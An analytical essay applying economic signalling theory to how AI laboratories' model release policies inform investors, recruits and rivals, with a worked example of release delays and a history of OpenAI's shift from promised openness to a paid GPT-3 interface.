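# AI release philosophies as signals to investors, recruits and rivals

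## What a release statement can tell investors, recruits and rivals

A release philosophy is an AI laboratory's public account of when, to whom and in what form it will release its models, and why. The laboratories discussed here are the companies that train the largest AI models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015 and later sold access to its models over the internet. Meta has published models for anyone to download. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both withholding their strongest models. Laboratories explain these choices in blog posts, policy documents and interviews, mostly in terms of safety and public benefit.

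Investors read a laboratory's release statements before putting in money, researchers read them before choosing an employer, and rival laboratories read them to guess what it will do next. None of these readers can look inside the laboratory, so they draw inferences from what it says and does. Economists call an act or statement that others interpret in this way a signal.

Laboratories have good reason to say they care about safety whether or not they do. A statement is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, cannot be checked and binds nobody. A costly signal is informative because a sender without the quality being signalled would find it too expensive to copy. A credible commitment is a promise that the sender will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes expensive. Which of these describes a release philosophy depends first on what the laboratory has chosen to do with its model.

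### The release options, from closed to open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, surveyed systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open models are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for their developers to control. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman saw two possible reasons: powerful models may need more safeguards before release, and large companies are the ones with the resources to build such models and keep them closed. An outsider therefore can't infer much about a developer's motive just from knowing that its model is closed.

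At the closed end, a laboratory uses a model only inside its own organisation and loses the sales it could have made. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two possible benefits. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory's scarcest and most valuable labour, could speed up the building of the next model, which might eventually be worth far more than the lost sales. Keeping the model private also denies competitors the use of it. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence at the time that laboratories were already moving this way. Their clearest example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it.

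By November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, had drawn on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." When a company sells a model, customers and critics notice faults, and the company often responds; *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no comparable outside check on internal use. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a laboratory is holding a model back out of fear or to pull ahead of its rivals.

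Restricted access is one step more open, with the laboratory giving the model to chosen partners but not to the public. The laboratory gives up most of the revenue and has to vet people. In return it gets some fees and fault reports from expert users, and its partners get a head start. The researcher Toby Shevlane called the technical side of this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as supplying a model through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access. Solaiman warns that access spreads beyond the chosen users, since they share screens and passwords, or pass on the model itself if they hold a copy.

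A paid interface (usually an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the laboratory's own servers) extends access to almost anyone who will pay. The laboratory earns money and a record of how people use the model. It can also fix or withdraw a hosted model with little disruption, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains. But it gives up some secrecy, because strangers probe the model for weaknesses and competitors measure it. According to Solaiman, outsiders used OpenAI's paid interface to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models, which the company had not released.

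Staged release can pass through several of these arrangements. The laboratory publishes a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few to many users, and looks for problems between steps. This delays full release but gives the laboratory a chance to find faults while the harm is still small. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months. The plan can also fail. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

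At the open end, the laboratory publishes a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Outsiders can then study the model thoroughly and build on it, which is valuable to a laboratory that lacks customers and wants attention. Openness also addresses the first consideration Solaiman lists, the concern that a few rich companies are gathering too much power over the technology. But users can remove the safety features, and the laboratory cannot easily see what they are doing. It can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot reliably withdraw the weights once they are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also reviews work by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who recommended against unrestricted release for the most capable models and proposed staged and gated access instead.

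### What each audience cannot see

Investors want to know how far ahead a laboratory is, and whether its managers have the discipline to avoid a disaster that would wipe out the lead. Customers can test a model that is on sale, but investors judging an unreleased model mostly have to rely on the laboratory's word. Large sums depend on these judgments. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A statement that a model is too dangerous to release bears on both concerns, because it suggests that the laboratory has a powerful model and managers prudent enough to withhold it.

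Recruits want to know what an employer will do when safety and revenue conflict. The economist Michael Spence mostly studied what employers cannot see in applicants, but he observes in a footnote to *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that applicants also have imperfect information about jobs and workplaces. Even employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If they are unsure, a candidate reading the company's blog can hardly be more certain.

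Rival laboratories want to know when a competitor's next model will arrive, and whether a delay reflects caution, a technical problem or a plan to leap ahead. Their conclusions affect their own decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a market in which laboratories have an incentive to weaken their safety standards once one of them does. A laboratory that would like to slow down worries that its rivals won't, so a promise to hold back if others do depends on each side's ability to tell what the other is doing.

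Investors, recruits and rivals see much the same acts. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that one public act can carry different information to workers, competitors and regulators, and that a company does not get to choose which of its visible acts outsiders treat as evidence. A quiet edit to a policy page may count for more than the press release. A company can also try giving different audiences different accounts, but the audiences may compare them. Rosenstock argues that explicit declarations of good intent cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because that would require a robust link between making the declaration and behaving accordingly. One way a company can create that link is by giving something up.

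### Why cost can make a signal informative

Spence asked how an employer could learn anything from a fact that applicants control, such as how much education they have. In the paper's numerical example, workers in Group I produce 1 for the employer and workers in Group II produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Anyone can acquire any amount of education, y, which costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. Education does not affect productivity in this example, so it matters only as a possible sign of it.

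Suppose the employer believes that anyone with education of at least y* produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays accordingly. Each applicant then chooses between no education at a wage of 1 and y* at a wage of 2, since education short of y* or beyond it brings no extra pay. Members of Group I choose no education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* > 1. Members of Group II choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. After hiring them, the employer finds that the belief was right and has no reason to change it, which is why Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming.

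A signal separates senders when only one kind uses it, and pools them when every kind does, so that the audience learns nothing from it. Spence's condition for separation is that the signal must cost less for senders who have the desirable quality. If education cost more and less productive workers the same, both groups would acquire the same amount and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A large expense is therefore informative only if it costs one kind of sender more than another.

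Spence also noticed that the sorting can be wasteful. Thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9 sort the applicants equally well, but the higher one leaves Group II worse off and helps nobody. One of his assumptions does not fit AI laboratories. His applicants are many and enter the market rarely, so they have no reputation for honest signalling to protect, and employers must rely on the cost of the signal instead. Laboratories are few and make announcements every few weeks, so their statements could be more credible than an anonymous applicant's, provided that a broken promise hurts them later.

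### How much free talk can convey

People can learn something from statements even when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true one. The paper also shows that talk informs the receiver better when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

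In a standard version of the model, a laboratory's carefulness lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A recruit wants to trust the laboratory exactly as much as it deserves, while the laboratory wants slightly more trust than that, say by 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust the recruit gives, so large misses are much worse than small ones. The laboratory cannot credibly announce its exact carefulness, because the recruit would expect it to exaggerate and would adjust the number downward.

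Two messages can still be credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A recruit who hears the lower one trusts the laboratory at 0.15, the midpoint of that range, and one who hears the higher trusts it at 0.65. A laboratory whose true value is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Laboratories below 0.3 do better with the lower message and those above do better with the higher one, so they all tell the truth, though only about which range they are in. If a laboratory wants at least 0.25 more trust than it deserves, even these two messages carry no information.

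Investors and recruits can't use a bare assurance of good values to tell careful laboratories from careless ones, because both kinds want the best researchers and the cheapest capital and so will give the same assurance. Statements between rivals may be more informative where the rivals share an interest, for example if each would rather everyone slowed down than continue a fast race.

The conclusion changes when the audience can verify what it hears. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, defines a game of verifiable information as one in which each type of sender has some signal that only that type can send. A sender's "type" is its hidden characteristic. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* discusses, alongside Crawford and Sobel's model, related models that assume senders may withhold information but cannot lie about it. Silence then becomes suspicious, since a laboratory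 with a good test result would normally publish it. Securities filings, in which a false statement can bring legal liability, fall between this case and cheap talk. Most release statements are much closer to cheap talk, because only the laboratory has the model and the results.

### Showing what one is like and binding what one will do

So far the hidden information has been what a laboratory is like now. A recruit planning to stay for five years also wants to know what it will do later, and an honest report of its present character does not settle that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for states, in particular how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It defines a commitment as a pledge about future action, and a credible commitment as one the other side believes. In game theory,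 the other side believes a pledge because keeping it will be rational when the time comes. The party making the pledge can achieve this by conveying information about its motives, or by changing its own later options so that breaking the pledge is no longer in its interest or no longer possible.

The second way is more demanding, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why the first is often too weak. Under what they call the power shift problem, a loss that looks heavy today may be trivial beside what the promiser stands to gain once it has become much more powerful. Under the type shift problem, the promiser can change character because the decision-makers leave or their aims change. Both problems can arise in a company. The founders who wrote a policy may leave, new shareholders may come in, and the revenue at stake in a three-month pause can multiply within a year. The analogy is loose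 in at least one respect, because courts and securities regulators can punish a company for breaking some undertakings, and no one can do quite the same to a superpower.

Which of the two things a signal achieves depends on the kind of cost it carries. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and whether they depend on what the sender does next. This gives four mechanisms, each of which a release decision can illustrate. The political scientist James Fearon had described two of them in 1997. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief that included a case study of language model releases.

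A sunk cost is one a laboratory bears now, regardless of what it does later. For example, a laboratory that delays a finished model for three months of outside testing loses three months of sales. Its willingness to accept that loss may reveal something about its priorities. But the loss gives it no reason to wait next time, because waiting again would not recover the money.

Installment costs come later, and they also don't depend on the laboratory's later conduct. For example, a laboratory might sign a multi-year contract for outside testers to examine every new model, which would take money and staff time and reduce its secrecy each year. The audience has to guess whether the laboratory will keep bearing these costs. Quek observes that some signals of this kind create a commitment problem of their own and need another mechanism to support them.

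Tying hands is the familiar kind of public promise, which brings a penalty only if it is broken. A laboratory announces that it will not release any model above a stated danger threshold until stated safeguards are in place. The promise itself adds no burden as long as the laboratory complies, but breaking it brings embarrassment, resignations and perhaps lawsuits. The promise's force depends entirely on the size of that penalty, so a laboratory has not tied its hands if it can rewrite the threshold with little objection.

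Reducible costs are costs that the sender takes on now and recovers if it keeps its word. Before finishing a model, a laboratory could hire the vetting staff, build the secure servers and sign the partner contracts that restricted access requires. It would have needed these anyway if it restricts the model, but it wastes the money if it publishes the weights. Patell and Guest discuss a blunter form, in which the promiser puts assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps the promise. They rate reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms, but admit that nobody has much experience of using them for restraint.

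Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The theory concerned states and the subjects were ordinary adults, so the results apply only loosely to venture capitalists. They do suggest that an audience may respond to how a cost works as well as to its size.

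Real decisions usually combine these mechanisms. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up some of the revenue it could have earned by selling access, as well as the option to restrict that model later. Patell and Guest call an action that removes an option in this way a foreclosure guarantee. The guarantee does not cover the laboratory's next model, which it remains free to close.

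### A delay, worked through in millions of dollars

Delaying a release is the most common safety signal that laboratories send, and a simple example shows when it should convince anyone. Suppose a finished model earns r = 100 a month once it is on sale, with all sums in millions of dollars. A careful laboratory values the harm prevented by each month of delay at h_careful = 60, and a less careful one values it at h_other = 10. Each month of waiting therefore costs the careful laboratory a net 40 and the other a net 90. A reputation for care is worth V = 200 to either laboratory, through cheaper capital and easier hiring.

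A delay of t months separates the two if

t(r − h_careful) ≤ V ≤ t(r − h_other).

The left side, 40t ≤ 200, means the delay is worthwhile for the careful laboratory only if it lasts at most 5 months. The right side, 200 ≤ 90t, means the delay must last at least about 2.2 months to keep the less careful laboratory from copying it. If the delay lasts one month, the less careful laboratory gives up 90 to gain 200, so it copies the delay and outsiders learn nothing from it. If the delay has to last six months, the careful laboratory would lose 240 for a reputation worth 200, so it would not delay.

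The waste Spence described also occurs here. A careful laboratory that convinces everyone with a delay of 2.2 months pays about 89 for a reputation worth 200, and a five-month delay would cost the full 200. The laboratory wants the shortest delay that convinces outsiders, which depends on what they find convincing.

Changing one number at a time shows how fragile the result is.

| Case | Reward for delaying | Monthly cost, careful laboratory | Monthly cost, less careful laboratory | Delays that separate |
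|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 40 | 90 | 2.2 to 5 months |
| "Too dangerous" also advertises capability | 350 | 40 | 90 | 3.9 to 8.75 months |
| Scarce computing power | 200 | −40 | 10 | 20 months or more |
| Less careful laboratory gains more from trust | 200 (careful), 500 (other) | 40 | 90 | none |

In the second row, the laboratory explains the delay by saying that the model is too dangerous to release. Investors infer that the model is very capable, which is worth another 150 to either kind of laboratory. A three-month delay no longer distinguishes the careful laboratory from the less careful one, because the less careful one now gives up 270 to gain 350. The careful laboratory has to wait at least 3.9 months to show that it is careful, even though it may only have described its model accurately.

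In the third row the laboratory is short of computing power and could not have served many customers anyway, so it loses only 20 in sales for each month of delay. This row has no capability bonus. The careful laboratory would now wait even if no one were watching, since it values the avoided harm at more than the lost sales. The less careful one loses only 10 a month, so it would copy any delay shorter than 20 months. Outsiders need to know r to interpret the delay, but the laboratory is the one that knows it.

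The last row illustrates Patell and Guest's objection to sunk costs as signals. They argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being thought restrained, and will therefore accept sunk costs to appear so. If a reputation for care is worth 500 to the less careful laboratory, perhaps because it has more to hide, it will copy any delay shorter than about 5.6 months. The careful laboratory will not delay for more than five months, so the length of a delay cannot distinguish the two.

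A careless laboratory with few customers can face the same cost of delay as a careful one. If it loses only 50 a month and values the avoided harm at 10, a delay costs it 40 a month, the same as the careful laboratory. From a delay, observers can infer at most the difference between the revenue a laboratory loses (r) and the value it places on avoided harm (h), and that difference can be small because demand is weak or because the laboratory cares a lot about harm.

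*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of a release in more detail, but includes no audience. Its laboratory maximises the welfare of people defending computer systems, minus a penalty for each week that it withholds a new model from attackers. It can release to everyone at once, give defenders early access for a chosen period, or withhold the model from both sides. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, the best choice in the paper's model was 24 weeks of early access for defenders. On the paper's scale, that delay carries a penalty of 1.2 and reduces defenders' losses by 3.48.

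The exact length of the optimal period deserves little weight, because Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate the capabilities from benchmark results and picked a cost of delay at which the choice was not trivial. Two features of their model are more useful. First, the harm avoided per month varies, whereas the arithmetic above assumes it is constant. The optimal period is finite because, past some point, the cost of another week's delay outweighs the added protection for defenders. Second, the protection comes from the gap between what defenders and attackers can use, and a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use creates no gap. By this reasoning, a laboratory that withholds a cyber-capable model from everyone has a weaker safety case than one that grants restricted access, though withholding may be quicker to announce and easier to defend in an interview.

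### Four questions for a release statement

The theory comes down to four questions to ask about any release statement, and the evidence needed to answer them is mostly mundane.

1. What did it cost? The cost to look for is the revenue, secrecy or freedom of action that the laboratory gave up, measured against what it would have done anyway. A delay by a company that had no servers to spare, or no finished product to sell, may have cost it close to nothing.

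2. Would a less careful laboratory have paid? This is Spence's condition, and it needs a comparison. If laboratories with very different reputations all make the same statement, it pools. The comparison has to include what the sender gains in publicity, since a warning that doubles as an advertisement is attractive to copy.

3. Who could check? In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the complaint about voluntary safety commitments is that the laboratories define what safety means, assess themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) offers some numbers on promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 on. Sixteen companies averaged 64% on public reporting, which anybody can look up. They averaged 23% on protecting their model weights from theft, and ten of the sixteen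 scored zero. A zero can mean that a company does little or that it discloses little, and an outsider has no way to know which.

4. Did it survive pressure? A promise gets its real test when a rival ships first, when a funding round is open or when the people who made it have left. Laboratories can revise their own policies unilaterally, so the revision history is evidence, including what changed and how soon after the promise began to bite. If the promise has not yet become expensive to keep, the answer is that nobody knows.

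## OpenAI from promised openness to a paid interface, 2015 to 2020

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. In its founding statement, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, head of the startup investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. OpenAI said its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

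The promise of openness was limited by safety, at least in its first version. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The text on OpenAI's website no longer includes "safely". Altman had also told Musk in November that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The founders left the rule out of their public statement.

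### Openness and recruitment

In their emails, many of which came out years later when Musk sued OpenAI, the founders treated the announcement largely as a way to hire people. Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He also proposed the $1 billion figure, because he thought the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a small part of the commitment that had impressed recruits and rivals.

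In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that if AI abilities grew very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

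OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to rebut Musk's claim that it had abandoned its mission. The main text of its post stops quoting Sutskever just before he mentions recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". That goes further than Sutskever, who gave safety as a reason for closing later and recruitment as a reason for staying open until then. Still, three weeks after the announcement, the founders privately expected to end a practice that a new employee could easily have taken as permanent. They did not hide this completely. When a *Wired* fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying this was the best approach for now but OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology.

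OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2015, so it lost little by publishing, but publishing also did little to set it apart. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Google, a company with shareholders, had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. OpenAI's non-profit structure and its offer to share patents were more distinctive than its papers.

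The researchers gave up more than OpenAI did. OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 each and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups, then added $100,000 just after the launch, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. One member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Accepting less was fairly good evidence that the researchers cared about OpenAI's mission, but they had much weaker evidence that OpenAI would go on caring about it.

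By early 2018 openness had begun to look like a competitive disadvantage. Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI lacked the money to compete with Google, working in the open might help Google, which could copy any advance and run it at larger scale. On the same day Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing. The founding statement had said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", but it counted blog posts and code as well as papers. Not encouraging papers therefore did not quite break the promise, though it might have surprised a recruit who had read the statement.

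### The Charter and its clause on stopping

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short list of principles. A little over two months earlier, Brockman had written to Musk that "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI had to do its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. He added that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He seems to have thought the principles were both right and useful, and it is hard to see how an outsider could have told how much each belief motivated him.

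OpenAI said in its Charter that it was then publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while it would share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. This was a candid warning to readers who remembered its 2015 promises that the policy would change. But OpenAI set no date or danger threshold, so any later choice to publish or withhold research would be consistent with this statement.

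OpenAI made a larger commitment in the clause on competition. It was worried about a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

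The clause takes effect only if somebody judges that the other project's chance of success is above 50%. The rival knows its own progress best and has reasons to conceal or exaggerate it. Somebody also has to judge that the rival has good values and takes enough care. OpenAI left that judgment to itself, even though a favourable verdict would mean giving up the race. The clause also does not bind a laboratory in the lead, and OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective.

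This is the kind of promise Quek calls tying hands, in which the promiser gives up nothing until the promise has to be kept. In 2018 that day looked distant. Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really arrive within ten years. A laboratory that did not intend to stop could have signed the same clause, unless it expected a heavy penalty for breaking it later.

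The non-profit's board was the most plausible enforcer of the Charter. When OpenAI set up a profit-making company in March 2019, it wrote in a draft of the announcement that investors and employees would all sign agreements putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. It also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if that meant reducing or eliminating payouts to investors. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, soon gained an effective veto over any merger. GeekWire, drawing on court filings, describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 under which major decisions, including mergers, needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (the investors), counted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. OpenAI could perhaps have assisted a rival without merging, by lending staff or computers.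 A merger would have been the fullest form of assistance, but it would have needed the consent of Microsoft, which had invested partly out of fear of Google.

The courts have not settled whether outsiders could enforce OpenAI's commitments. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI has a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors', and treats the Charter as a description of that duty. Musk's lawsuit over the founding mission ended without a ruling on the substance. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had denied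 ever promising to stay a non-profit.

OpenAI continued to use the clause as evidence of good faith. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, listed the clause among the arrangements that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) did not repeat the clause in *Our principles*, which set out the company's current thinking. He instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. The original clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

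### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's publishing clause ten months later. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with fairly coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), dated 14 February, announced that OpenAI would release a technical paper and a much smaller version but withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter in the post and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

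OpenAI published the other versions of GPT-2 over the following nine months. The second came out in May, when OpenAI also shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security research. The third followed in August and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI wanted to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects before it released the next. It first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.

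OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a version of its own model that matched the sizes already public. OpenAI counted this as evidence that coordination was possible. The spread of the policy also suggests that very different organisations sacrificed little by holding a model back for a few months, so outsiders could infer little about any one of them from that choice.

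Research during the delay gave reasons for worry. Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group they surveyed judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

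OpenAI nevertheless released the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and argued that the last step added little risk. People had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The finding about misuse deserves less weight than later retellings give it. OpenAI made it when the public had only had the smaller versions and copies others had built, so it could not show how people would use the full model. An absence of misuse could also mean either that staged release had prevented it or that the danger had never existed.

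Altman wrote in 2026 that the fear of publishing GPT-2's weights was "a misplaced worry", although it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. The fear could still have been sincere, and the question in 2019 was whether OpenAI really held it.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. The sceptics had some evidence: OpenAI had announced text samples "of unprecedented quality" from a model that outsiders could not test, the news had made a small laboratory famous, and the announcement ended with the words "we're hiring". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on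 the website of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out the case for releasing the model, which it said had received little thoughtful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI's conduct suggests it was sincere, because it acted throughout as if it were running the experiment it had described. It gave the model to researchers who might embarrass it, published their unwelcome results, and within nine months released the weights of all four versions, which a company that relied on mystery would have withheld. But it had already had the publicity by then, and the delay lost it no sales because it had no product. It mainly lost goodwill among researchers who expected openness.

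OpenAI also chose the partners who checked its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets early access during a staged release, partly because auditors may otherwise worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results.

Commentators brought up GPT-2 again in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's February 2019 post, later helped found Anthropic.

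### The money over the same months

While its researchers were preparing and releasing GPT-2, OpenAI was looking for far more money than donors had provided. Brockman and Sutskever had concluded in 2017 that AGI would take enormous computing power, and that July Brockman outlined a possible plan to add a for-profit company from 2018. In December 2018 Musk, by then off the board, told them they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

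| Date | Model releases and policy | Money and structure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | | Altman plans an investment with returns capped at 50 times |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes the Charter | |
| December 2018 | | Altman is working on a computing deal with Microsoft |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes the 124-million version | |
| March 2019 | | OpenAI creates its capped-profit company |
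| May 2019 | 355-million version | |
| July 2019 | | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| August 2019 | 774-million version | |
| November 2019 | Full 1.5-billion version | |
| June 2020 | Paid interface to GPT-3 | |
| September 2020 | | Microsoft licenses GPT-3 exclusively |

The capped-profit company could take private investment, but the non-profit controlled it and owned any returns above a limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. GeekWire reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

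GPT-2 cannot have caused OpenAI's turn to private capital, because Altman was already planning the capped investment eleven months before the model was announced. The search for capital could have influenced the announcement. Altman was courting Microsoft before and after it, and by early March 2019 he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, so a burst of attention for a powerful language model came at a convenient time. But the timing would look much the same if OpenAI's policy staff had worried about fake news while its executives separately raised money.

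Microsoft's messages give other reasons for investing. In early 2018 its executives found OpenAI demanding and not very interesting as a customer. By June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had studied how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models and "got very, very worried". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. GPT-2 may well have helped persuade them by demonstrating OpenAI's ability, but neither man mentions the company's caution as a reason. The documents are a partial record that Musk's side selected for a lawsuit, so OpenAI's caution may still have mattered.

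The timing of GPT-2's full release counts against the theory that OpenAI was already withholding the model to protect revenue. When the Microsoft deal was announced in July, OpenAI explained that building a product to cover its costs would mean "changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (quoted in Willison 2026). Four months later it gave away the full GPT-2. By then, however, several groups could build an equivalent, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model more than five times the size, so the model may have had little commercial value left.

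### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters that it described in a paper in May 2020. The next month it began to sell access through an interface and kept the weights private. It did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until 2025. OpenAI said it was selling access because the income would pay for research, safety and policy work, because smaller companies would struggle to run so large a model, and because it could respond to misuse more easily than if the weights were public. In September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model. Musk called this "the opposite of open" and said that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The following month Nadella told colleagues that they needed to think about Musk's criticism.

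OpenAI's concern about misuse was a good reason to keep the weights, since it could cut off a spammer only while it held them. But paid access also brought in income. A laboratory that cared only about revenue would have made the same choice and could have given the same safety explanation, so OpenAI's statement is hard to interpret.

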